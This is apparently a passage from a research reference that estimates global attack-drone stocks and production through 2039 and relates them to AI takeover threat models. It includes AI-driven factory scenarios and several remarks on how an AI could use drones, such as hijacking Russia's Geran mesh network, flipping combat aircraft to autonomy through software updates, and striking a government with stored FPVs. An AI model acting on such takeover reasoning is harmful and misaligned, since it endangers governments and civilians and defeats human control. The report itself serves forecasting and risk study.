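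The government might cancel the contracts instead. Just Security warns that a quick peace would suddenly reduce demand for an industry built to make 7 million drones a year. Private companies make about 90% of Ukraine's FPVs and have no guaranteed orders, so many would close or turn to civilian products. Cost alone would not force the government to cancel. At $400 each, 6.6 million FPVs a year cost $2.6 billion, and Powers reported in October that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused. It is much less certain that donors would keep paying for drones that nobody was firing.

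Even a severe cut in production would not necessarily shrink the stock. If the average holding time rose from 30 days to two years, 740 new drones a day, or 4% of the wartime rate, would maintain a stock of 540,000. At a fifth of the wartime rate, or 3,600 a day, Ukraine would hold 2.6 million after two years.

Many of those drones would have weak batteries or outdated radios, although the brigades that now rework new deliveries could also rework old ones. A drone that is useless on the front line might still work against a government building in a city without modern jammers, so a takeover estimate should write off old stock more slowly than an army would.

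Exports would move some of the drones and much of the manufacturing to other countries. Just Security reports that Ukraine has opened ten weapons export offices in Europe and offers buyers production templates and engineering help to build their own drones. Selling a drone to Poland moves it from Ukraine's stock to Poland's, while a licensed factory adds new drones to the world total for years.

Russia is likely to keep more of its production going. Its arms industry relies on large state companies with long-term guaranteed contracts, and a government can maintain those contracts in peacetime to preserve jobs and prepare for another war. Syrskyi says Russia wants its drone forces to reach nearly 210,000 people by 2030. If Russia cut drone deliveries from 14,000 to 3,000 a day and kept each drone for two years, those forces would have about 2.2 million drones.

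## Counting combat aircraft, vessels, ground robots and long-range drones

Nearly all the drones in the national estimates are small ones that fly a few kilometres and destroy themselves. Adding 500 combat aircraft would barely change the Russian or Ukrainian total, even though each aircraft can carry far more than an FPV, fly much further and return for another mission. The US military is buying both kinds. *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a plan for vast numbers of cheap, disposable drones and a smaller number of capable, expensive combat vehicles.

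Reusable machines also accumulate. An air force that buys 50 aircraft a year and keeps each for 15 years eventually has 750, while an army that receives 50 FPVs a year and uses each after 30 days holds about four at a time. Annual purchases that look trivial beside FPV production can therefore build a substantial fleet by the late 2030s.

Long-range one-way drones don't accumulate like this in wartime. They need a separate count because each carries about 25 times as much explosive as a typical FPV and flies dozens of times as far.

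### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. The planned fleet has grown quickly. The initial goal was 100 by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In April 2026 the Air Force told Congress it would buy more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. By September it planned for at least 500 by 2032, plus 500 other new drones to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 CCAs, writes Seck (2026) in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

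None of these figures describes aircraft in service. The Air Force has awarded the first production contracts, so at the end of 2026 it probably has little more than test aircraft. Factory capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Reaching 500 by the end of 2032 would take about 83 a year from 2027, and Anduril, one of the manufacturers, says its line can already deliver up to 150 a year (The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*). Funding is less certain. The Air Force requested $1.43 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027, up from $891 million the year before, and would need to keep spending heavily for several years.

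China has comparable aircraft but has not published fleet sizes. Its GJ-11 is a stealthy "flying wing", an aircraft with no separate body or tail. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Beijing publicised the GJ-11's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. In August, Chinese state television had shown the GJ-3A, the newest member of a larger propeller-type drone family. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese magazine editor who said the GJ-3A's maximum takeoff weight was probably more than six tonnes.

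Chinese fighter pilots also train with simulated uncrewed wingmen, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). This suggests the air force expects ordinary pilots to work with such aircraft, but simulator training doesn't show that any have been built.

China has also converted old J-6 fighters, which are copies of the Soviet MiG-19, into drones that could serve as decoys or very large one-way weapons. China does not disclose how many it has converted. Unlike drones still in production, these are limited in number by how many usable J-6s China has.

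### Vessels and ground robots

The best 2026 figure for US vessels is the "over 100" surface and underwater craft that the War Department sent to Central Command. This is a minimum for the whole US fleet because it covers only one command, but it may include unarmed craft. The department plans to expand deliveries to its Pacific and European commands, according to the release in Seapower Magazine, which gives no quantities.

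Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive boats, and China has built the armed JARI-USV-A, but neither fact is enough to estimate the size of a fleet. Miscounting such vessels would have little effect on most takeover estimates. They could blockade a port or attack a coastal city, but they could not reach a government further inland unless they carried missiles or drones.

Ground robots could matter more because they can hold territory. In April 2026 Ukraine's General Staff said the country was replacing soldiers with ground robots and making tens of thousands of these robots a year. RBC-Ukraine also reported that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots.

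Many of Ukraine's robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, so the number of armed ones is much lower. If Ukraine makes 30,000 robots a year, arms 10% of them and loses each after three months, it has about 750 armed robots at a time. The armed share and the three months are guesses, and the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. It is still likely to be in the hundreds or low thousands, compared with roughly half a million FPVs.

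### Long-range drones: Geran, FP-1 and LUCAS

Russia makes its own versions of Iran's Shahed-136 under the name Geran. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (20 October 2026) reports Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia produces about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones. About 4,000 are jet-powered drones and 2,000 are standard propeller-driven Geran-2s, for a total of roughly 6,000 attack drones a month.

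In 2025 Russia's main factory, at Yelabuga, was already assembling about 5,000 Shahed-type drones a month, so the number has risen only modestly since then. The drones have become much faster, however. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 km/h, while the new jet models fly at 400–500 km/h, giving air defences less time to shoot them down.

Other estimates of jet production are lower. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* gives 3,000 a month for the two newest models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and its *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000. Russia has been changing its production lines quickly, so the estimates may differ partly because they were made in different months.

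Estimates of the stock also differ. Ukrainian intelligence counted about 6,200 Gerans of all types in reserve, while the second UNITED24 article reports about 10,000 propeller-driven attack drones alone. At 6,000 a month, a stock of 6,200 implies a holding time of 31 days. Some drones leave much sooner. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes one Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, only a week after its satellite receiver was installed.

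Russia may expand production further. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more airframes a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, they imply a baseline of about 36,000 drones a year, or 3,000 a month, which is half the current rate estimated by Ukrainian intelligence. The documents may use an older baseline or exclude some models, so applying the 78% to today's 6,000 a month could exaggerate the increase.

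Ukraine's best-documented equivalent is the FP-1, made by Fire Point. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* reported a rate of 100 a day in 2025, or about 36,000 a year. That was more than the 30,000 long-range drones of all kinds that President Zelensky had planned for the year. Output may have changed a great deal since.

The American LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System) is also based on the Shahed. US forces first used it in the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March 2026 that the arsenal numbered "in the dozens", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported a plan for mass production.

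If the 1,300 attack drones that Central Command had received by early November were all LUCAS, and nearly all arrived after Michael's remark, deliveries averaged about 170 a month. Production could also spread to remote sites. The manufacturer Machina has a $9 million contract to show that its robotic equipment can build LUCAS there, according to Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*. This demonstration has so far added almost nothing to the stock.

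| | Geran (Russia) | FP-1 (Ukraine) | LUCAS (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones per month | About 6,000 | About 3,000 (2025 rate) | About 170 |
| Payload | 50 kg to just over 100 kg | 50 kg | 18 kg |
| Range | 1,000–2,500 km | 1,000 km | 650–800 km |
| Price | $35,000–50,000 | $55,000 | Up to $55,000 |
| Payload built per month | 300 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 3 tonnes |

The Geran's range and lower price are for the propeller-driven Shahed design and come from CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* and *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. The LUCAS payload is from Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Accelerates LUCAS Loitering Munition Deployment for Modern Battlefield Combat*. The last row uses a 50 kg warhead for every Geran, although Russia has fitted some with warheads of about 90 kg and others with two smaller ones that total just over 100 kg.

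Russia makes about 35 times as many of these drones as the United States, and their combined payload is about 100 times as large. China is missing from the table because it has not disclosed production of its own Shahed-like drone, the Feilong-300D. TWZ quotes a social media post that puts the drone's price at $10,000 and its range at over 1,000 km. If that price is right, China could buy several for the cost of one LUCAS.

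### Which of these machines steer themselves

The early Gerans clearly belonged in the middle count, since they had no way to communicate with their crews after launch.

Newer Gerans allow more human control. Since the summer of 2025 Russia has fitted them with radios that form a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for those nearby. An operator in Russia can watch live video from a drone deep over Ukraine and redirect the drone to a different target. CSIS reports that by early 2026 all series of Geran were joining these networks. They still belong in the middle count as long as they can fall back on their stored coordinates when the link fails.

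To use the early Gerans, an AI would have had to change their targets before launch. The radios might let an AI that broke into the mesh network redirect drones that human crews had already launched.

Gerans also depend on satellite navigation, and a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half of those launched on some nights. Russia has responded with better antennas, which have as many as 16 receiving elements, up from four.

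Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* describes a plan, announced in May 2026, to add software to LUCAS that would handle navigation and coordination while one operator supervised several drones. LUCAS stays in the middle count unless the department also lets it choose its own targets.

CCAs will fly themselves, with humans assigning their tasks. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous, which would keep them out of the narrow count. But the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* explains that the service buys the software separately from the aircraft so that it can update one without replacing the other. A software update could therefore quickly move existing CCAs into the narrow count.

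Uncrewed vessels can generally follow a planned route, but operators often steer explosive boats in the final approach. Those boats belong in the wide count unless they can finish the attack without an operator. Most ground robots belong there too, since they have to cope with mud, rubble and ditches that an aircraft can fly over.

### 1,000 long-range drones against 100,000 FPVs

For about the same money, a government could buy either 1,000 Shahed-type drones at $35,000 each ($35 million) or 100,000 FPVs at $400 each ($40 million).

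The comparison below gives each long-range drone a 50 kg warhead and a range of 1,000 km, the low end of the published figures. The FPV's range is 15 km, the distance flown in the latest US competition. Its 2 kg payload is an assumption, since crews fit many different warheads.

| | 1,000 long-range drones | 100,000 FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| Total payload | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Range | 1,000 km | 15 km |
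| Area within reach of one launch site | 3.1 million km² | 700 km² |
| Payload × range | 50,000 tonne-km | 3,000 tonne-km |

The FPVs carry four times as much explosive in total as the long-range drones, but from one site they can reach an area slightly smaller than New York City. The long-range drones can reach an area about five times the size of Ukraine. Multiplying payload by range puts the long-range drones ahead by a factor of 17.

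The FPVs' lead in total payload is less certain than their disadvantage in range. If each FPV carried only 1 kg and each long-range drone carried the heaviest Geran load, each group would carry about 100 tonnes. No plausible change in the FPVs' range would close the 67-fold gap in range.

Range matters less if someone can bring the FPVs close to their targets. Soldiers or human accomplices could truck them there, and in March 2026 observers saw a Geran carrying two FPVs to release in flight. An AI without human helpers would have more trouble moving 100,000 boxed drones across a country. But if an army already stored them in the capital, their short range would hardly matter for an attack on the government there.

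### Ranking countries by payload

The next table applies the same payloads to the central estimates for the end of 2026. Russia's long-range figure is Ukrainian intelligence's estimate of 6,200 drones. Fire Point's drones carry out just over half of Ukraine's long-range strikes, so the country as a whole may make somewhat under 200 a day, and a month's supply would be about 5,000. The US figure assumes 2,000 drones with the LUCAS payload of 18 kg, and China's assumes a payload of 50 kg per drone.

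| Country | Short-range drones | Long-range drones | Total payload | Long-range payload alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 560,000 | 6,200 | 1,430 tonnes | 310 tonnes |
| Ukraine | 540,000 | 5,000 | 1,330 tonnes | 250 tonnes |
| China | 187,500 | 7,500 | 750 tonnes | 375 tonnes |
| United States | 34,000 | 2,000 | 104 tonnes | 36 tonnes |

Ranking countries by total payload instead of pieces gives the same order, because Russia and Ukraine have so many FPVs, but it changes the gaps. Russia has 2.9 times as many drones as China but only 1.9 times the payload. The United States falls further behind China, with about a fifth as many pieces but only about a seventh of the payload.

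If only long-range payload is counted, China moves from third to first, and Russia and Ukraine each drop a place. This result is fragile because the estimate of 7,500 long-range drones for China is one of the weakest in the table. The low case for China was about 600, which would give it 30 tonnes and put it last. The high case was 45,000, or 2,250 tonnes, far more than the other three combined. Russia would also regain first place if it had 10,000 Gerans in storage.

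Leaving out aircraft probably understates the totals for China and the United States most. If China had 200 converted J-6s that could each carry 500 kg, they would add 100 tonnes to its total, nearly as much as all the US drones in the table. Reusable aircraft are harder to add because the total payload they deliver depends on how many missions they survive. One that carried 500 kg on each of 20 missions would deliver 10 tonnes, as much as 5,000 FPVs, but one shot down on its first mission might deliver nothing.

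## Projecting stocks to 2030, 2035 and 2039

A projection of a drone stock repeats one sum for every year:

next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − drones used − drones retired

In symbols, S(t+1) = S(t) + D − U − R, where S(t) is the stock at the end of year t, and D, U and R are the numbers delivered, used and retired over the following year. Used drones include those that crash in training or go to an ally. Retired drones are those too old or outdated to keep.

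In peacetime, armies use up few drones, so most leave the stock through retirement. If each drone lasts L years, about S/L retire each year. The stock stops growing when deliveries equal retirements, so D = S/L, or S = D × L. This is the holding-time rule again, with service life as the holding time. A country that receives 1 million drones a year and keeps each for three years ends up with 3 million, but reaching that level takes time. If it starts with none and retires a third of its existing stock each year, it has 1 million after one year, 1.7 million after two and 2.4 million after four.

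Service life matters less when deliveries grow fast, because most of the stock is then new. If each drone lasts exactly three years and deliveries double every year, the stock is 1.75 times the latest year's deliveries (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), compared with three times if deliveries are constant.

### Four cases for one country

Suppose a country holds 200,000 attack drones at the end of 2026, receives 500,000 in 2027 and loses a third of its existing stock each year in peacetime. Its stock after 2027 depends on later deliveries and losses.

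| Case | 2030 | 2035 | 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady peacetime buying | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Arms race, deliveries grow 25% a year | 2.0 million | 6.4 million | 15.6 million |
| Great-power war, 2031–2033 | 1.2 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| AI-driven factories, output doubles yearly from 2031 | 1.2 million | 24 million | 384 million |

With steady buying, the stock nearly stops growing by 2035, while in the arms race it never levels off. Growth of 25% a year is slightly slower than the recent trend in drone production, though it may sound extreme for a military budget. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that world output of all drones, civilian and military, has been doubling every 33 months, or growing about 29% a year.

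A war first reduces the stock, then raises it as production grows. If the country uses 10,000 drones a day, about the low end of Ukraine's rate in mid-2026, and receives only 1,370, its 1.2 million drones last under five months. In the Second World War, according to Denain and Rivière, US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks about 4.5-fold. At the slower of those rates, drone deliveries would rise tenfold in a little over two years. The table assumes that by the end of the war the country receives 14,000 drones a day and holds 30 days' supply, and that it then cuts deliveries by 80%. It still buys twice as many drones a year as before the war, so its stock in 2039 is larger than under steady buying.

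### Factories run by AI

The last row of that table depends on the idea of an industrial explosion. Today a company that builds a second factory must also find workers for it. If AI-controlled robots could do the work, factories could build their own workers, and output could keep compounding.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has developed the idea furthest. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories become able to build more of themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week, and the natural resources that could limit it. If drone production doubled every week, a country's output would rise from a rate of 500,000 a year to over 500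 million a year in ten weeks, so a forecast of its stock in a given year would be of little use.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where a superintelligent AI plans the factories and instructs the people who build them. By the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster. The scenario bases this partly on the conversion of car factories to aircraft and tank production in the Second World War, and partly on the observation that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and some is used to build weapons.

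A million robots a month is 12 million a year. By the central estimates, Ukraine and Russia together already receive almost that many FPV drones a year. The robots in the scenario would be much more complex than FPVs, but the comparison shows that attack drones are among the easiest machines to make in such numbers, and that an arsenal of millions of them does not require an industrial explosion.

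In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar growth rate from economic data. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, and calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With production methods from 2017, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half the output goes to consumers instead, it doubles every 20 months. The calculation assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or new production technology.

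Binder also models the start, which is much slower because few factories are automated and machine tools are scarce. Total output takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four years to double. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The hypothetical country above skips this stage, so its 384 million drones are an upper illustration. If yearly doubling began in 2033 instead of 2031, the country would hold 96 million in 2039, a quarter as many.

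The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts since publishing *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. If the robot factories were delayed in proportion, they would reach a million robots a month between mid-2029 and late 2030 instead of at the end of 2028. But the comparison mostly covers software and the AI companies, so it is little evidence of whether factories could grow that fast. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

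The same team's *AI 2040* describes such a slowdown, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and negotiate severe limits on robot production. Even so, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months, according to a footnote. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

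Critics doubt that robots will follow so quickly from clever software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that accounts of an intelligence explosion never specify which robotics problems engineers would have to solve. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype of a humanlike robot and 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones. He cites a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere but had not done so six years later. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without humans within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

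Others think the forecasts are too cautious. One reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggested in a comment that robots could be built from living tissue, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days.

Lee's strongest point is that a robot that breaks down after a week is of little use in a factory. A one-way drone only has to work once, so poor durability would slow the machines that build drones more than the design of the drones. Ordinary factories with human staff could also expand a long way first. Denain and Rivière, who leave superintelligence and robot-built robots out of their analysis, consider 100–200 million drones a year achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They call 300–500 million ambitious but physically plausible. These totals include civilian drones, and the assumed surge in demand comes from robots useful enough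 to replace much manual labour.

### Inputs for the national projections

The projections below are this reference's own calculations. Like the estimates for the end of 2026, they cover one-way attack drones of every range. The low case is steady peacetime buying, the central case is a moderate build-up, and the high case is a fast arms race. None includes a new great-power war or AI-driven factories.

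Each cell below gives the low, central and high input.

| | Starting stock | Deliveries in first year | Yearly growth in deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (from 2027) | 15,000 / 35,000 / 100,000 | 50,000 / 150,000 / 500,000 | 0 / 15% / 25% |
| China (from 2027) | 30,000 / 200,000 / 1 million | 50,000 / 200,000 / 1 million | 0 / 15% / 25% |
| Russia (from 2028) | 100,000 / 550,000 / 2 million | 300,000 / 1.1 million / 2.5 million | 0 / 5% / 10% |
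| All others (from 2028) | 150,000 / 680,000 / 2 million | 300,000 / 1.6 million / 4.5 million | 0 / 5% / 10% |

The low case assumes that half of the existing drones leave the stock each year, the central case a third and the high case a quarter. These rates correspond to average lives of two, three and four years. For the United States, the central case gives 35,000 × 2/3 + 150,000 = 173,000 drones at the end of 2027. Deliveries then rise to 172,500, so the stock at the end of 2028 is 288,000. Later years use the same calculation.

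The American figure of 150,000 includes the second Drone Dominance order of about 60,000, some of the later rounds, and separate purchases by the services. It is well below what officials have promised. The Chinese figure of 200,000 is about 50% above the central estimate of recent yearly deliveries. Deliveries grow faster in these two countries because they start from a small base, while Russia and Ukraine already have industries built for a major war.

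The calculation assumes that the war in Ukraine ends around the close of 2027 and that stocks stay constant until then. After the war, Russia's central deliveries fall to about 3,000 a day and Ukraine's to 1 million a year, around 15% of the 2026 rate.

### Taiwan, Europe and India

Ukraine dominates the "all others" group, but many other countries could build substantial stocks. Even before the full-scale war in Ukraine, 95 countries had active military drones and 33 were producing small models, according to Gettinger's *The Drone Databook* (2019).

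The evidence for individual countries in this group is weaker than for the three powers, so the deliveries below are planning assumptions based on what each country might need. The table shows the central case.

| | Deliveries in 2028 | Stock in 2030 | Stock in 2035 | Stock in 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,000,000 | 2.4 million | 3.8 million | 4.7 million |
| Rest of Europe, without Russia | 300,000 | 690,000 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
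| India | 100,000 | 230,000 | 380,000 | 470,000 |
| Taiwan | 50,000 | 115,000 | 190,000 | 230,000 |
| Everyone else | 150,000 | 350,000 | 560,000 | 700,000 |

Taiwan has the clearest reason to stockpile drones early, since a Chinese blockade could cut off finished drones and parts. A stock of 115,000 would last about ten days at Ukraine's mid-2026 rate of use. Taiwan might use drones more slowly, because an invading force would be most exposed while crossing the strait and landing. Even so, a government that expected a long siege would want far more drones than it has in the central case.

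European countries have less need for stocks on their own soil if their factories can expand quickly. They also have more industry to draw on. Gettinger found exported drones from 19 countries in military service, and ten of those countries were European, not counting Russia or Turkey. The assumed 300,000 drones a year would be spread over dozens of armed forces, and 30 of them averaging 10,000 each would reach that total.

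India has disputed land borders with China and Pakistan, where short-range drones are more useful than across the Taiwan Strait. Its forces already fly drones there. Gettinger records that an Indian Heron, a large reconnaissance drone, crashed inside China in 2017 on the disputed Doklam plateau. India's figure of 100,000 a year is half of China's and could be wrong by a factor of five.

The "Everyone else" row includes Iran, Israel, Turkey, Japan and the two Koreas. Iran launched so many drones in 2026 that it alone could make this estimate too low.

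### Projected stocks

All figures are in millions of drones, in the order low / central / high.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 / 7.4 | 0.1 / 1.9 / 18 |
| China | 0.1 / 0.7 / 4.6 | 0.1 / 1.5 / 15 | 0.1 / 2.5 / 36 |
| Russia | 0.5 / 2.6 / 7.3 | 0.6 / 4.1 / 15 | 0.6 / 5.1 / 22 |
| All others | 0.5 / 3.8 / 13 | 0.6 / 6.0 / 26 | 0.6 / 7.5 / 40 |
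| **World** | **1.3 / 7.6 / 27** | **1.4 / 13 / 63** | **1.4 / 17 / 117** |

The low and high figures in the world rows are the sums of every country's low and high cases. The true range is probably narrower, because the low total would require all the great powers to lose interest at once. The high cases are more likely to occur together, since one country's purchases give its rivals a reason to buy.

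In the central case, the world stock grows from about 1.5 million at the end of 2026 to 17 million in 2039, even though annual drone deliveries fall from almost 12 million to about 6.5 million. The stock grows because armies at peace keep drones for years instead of weeks.

For the same reason, a longer war in Ukraine would make the 2030 stock smaller. If Russia and Ukraine were still using drones about as fast as they received them, each would hold roughly half a million, and the central estimate of the world total for 2030 would be 3.7 million instead of 7.6 million.

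### Money, parts, ageing and operators

At $3,000 each, the $16.9 billion US request for uncrewed systems would buy at most 5.6 million small drones, and most of the money will buy other things. The central case's 800,000 American deliveries in 2039 would cost $2.4 billion. The high case reaches 7.3 million deliveries that year, which would cost $22 billion, so it requires either cheaper drones or a much larger budget.

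If money is short, the Pentagon might also cut other weapons first. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael would consider cutting expensive traditional systems to protect cheap autonomous ones. Michael also conceded that without the extra $350 billion the administration wanted for defence, the department could not buy as many drones or move as fast.

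Parts are a serious limit on drone production in the United States but a minor one worldwide. American manufacturers delivered at most about 5,000 Drone Dominance drones a month in the summer of 2026, and the central case needs 12,500 a month from all programmes in 2027. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. The high case for all countries would need about 42 million drones in 2039. If each had one camera and a 0.2 kWh battery, they would use less than 1% of either supply. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first, but they think propeller production would be fairly easy to scale up.

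Ageing is harder to judge because armies have little experience of storing FPVs for years. Maintaining a stock of 3 million drones that last three years takes a million new ones a year, which costs $3 billion at the American price and $400 million at the Ukrainian one. A government may therefore prefer to pay for spare factory capacity, especially if it can make its own parts. That would bring its stock closer to the low case.

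A shortage of operators limits how fast an army can use its drones more than how many it can own. Russia wants nearly 210,000 people in its drone forces by 2030. If a quarter of them worked in FPV crews of four and each crew launched five drones a day, the crews would use about 66,000 drones a day and exhaust the central estimate of Russia's 2030 stock in 40 days. An army with fewer crews would have less reason to buy so many drones. Software that lets one person direct several drones would make the number of operators less of a limit.

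### The Geneva decision

International rules could also limit stocks, but probably not soon. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

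The projections assume that this process has no effect on the total. A draft would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest. A rule against weapons that choose their own targets could reduce the narrow count considerably if states complied, but it would still allow FPVs with human pilots. The wide count would hardly change, because a government could keep the same drones and leave the forbidden software uninstalled. A limit on the number of drones, with inspections, would reduce stocks more, but small drones are easy to hide.

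### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts from before the war in Ukraine were far too low. In 2019 Gettinger confirmed 21,000 military drones in service worldwide and thought the real number was probably above 30,000. The count had no quantities for China or Iran and left out ground and sea vehicles. Most of the small drones it included were unarmed reconnaissance models. The four national estimates for the end of 2026 add up to about 1.3 million attack drones, more than 40 times Gettinger's higher figure, even though they exclude reconnaissance drones.

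Jane's forecast that more than 63,000 new drones and more than 30,000 ground vehicles would enter service worldwide over ten years, according to Forces News' *World's Militaries 'Ramping Up Use Of Unmanned Vehicles'*. In *Militaries Ramping Up*, IHS Jane's said its ground vehicle forecast covered 2016 to 2025 and that it expected most of the vehicles to replace old ones. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine alone made 63,000 drones in about six days. Its General Staff now describes making tens of thousands of ground robots a year, so Ukraine may match the ten-year world forecast for ground vehicles in about a year.

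Teal Group, a market research firm, made similar errors for the United States. It forecast that American output of "mini" drones would rise from 2,530 in 2017 to 4,439 in 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Military UAV Market To Top $83B*. The Drone Dominance manufacturers had delivered three times that many by late August, though their drones are cheaper and of a different type.

Forecasts of spending were more accurate. Teal Group (2019) expected the value of world military drone production to grow from $7.3 billion in 2019 to $10.2 billion in 2029, or about 3.4% a year. The US request for uncrewed systems in 2027 already exceeds the 2029 figure, but is less than twice as large, whereas Ukraine's output exceeded the Jane's forecast a hundredfold. Price explains much of the difference, since Teal's mini drones cost $50,000–65,000 each and a Ukrainian FPV costs about $400. The analysts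 had extended the trend of a market for reusable reconnaissance aircraft and did not foresee a new kind of weapon that troops would use like ammunition.

The Replicator target, by contrast, was too high, with only hundreds of the promised thousands delivered by around the deadline. Government targets tend to be too high because officials announce them before manufacturers have the parts and contracts. Market forecasts can be too low because forecasters assume that armies will keep buying the same things. The central case therefore discounts American promises heavily, while the high case allows for growth that no current budget supports. A surprise as large as the one that Jane's missed would still fall outside the range, because the high case for the world in 2039 is only about seven times the central one.

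### The input that matters most

The table below changes one input at a time for every country and leaves the rest at their central values.

| Input changed | World stock in 2039 |
|---|---|
| First-year deliveries, low to high | 4–52 million |
| Growth in deliveries, low to high | 9–30 million |
| Service life, two to four years | 12–21 million |
| Starting stock, low to high | 17 million throughout |

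The projected stocks depend most on the level of peacetime deliveries. Much of the uncertainty about that level comes from not knowing how far Russia and Ukraine will cut production after the war, since even a small fraction of their wartime output is more than the United States or China is known to buy.

Current stocks hardly affect the 2039 projection, because almost every drone that exists today will be gone by then. Starting China at a million drones instead of 30,000 changes its projected 2039 stock by about 5,000. Proof that Poly Technologies had delivered its reported order would therefore matter mainly as evidence of how many drones China is willing to buy each year.

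AI-driven factories would matter more than all four inputs. If output doubles every year, starting two years earlier makes the stock about four times larger, a bigger change than doubling the service life would make. The date when factories can expand without more human workers is therefore a larger source of uncertainty about late-2030s stocks than anything in today's procurement plans.

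## Converting a stock into fighting power

A million attack drones would deliver fewer than a million effective strikes. Some would fail to take off, and others would be too far from any target. Jammers and air defences would stop many of those that flew, and others would miss or find nothing worth hitting. Each stage removes a share of the drones that survived the previous one, so a few moderate losses in a row leave only a small part of the stock.

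### From a million drones to effective strikes

The most complete published success and failure rates for FPV drones come from a single Ukrainian team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports them from six months as a volunteer in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. About a quarter of the drones could not fly because of a fault. Of every 100 that flew, 43 hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31, interference from other drones at least 3 and Ukraine's own jammers about 3. Another 10 or so hit the target but did not explode, which leaves about 10 that missed, crashed or ran out of battery.

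The success rate falls to 20–30% if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or jamming. The 43% figure is more useful here, because a drone that isn't launched can often be used later.

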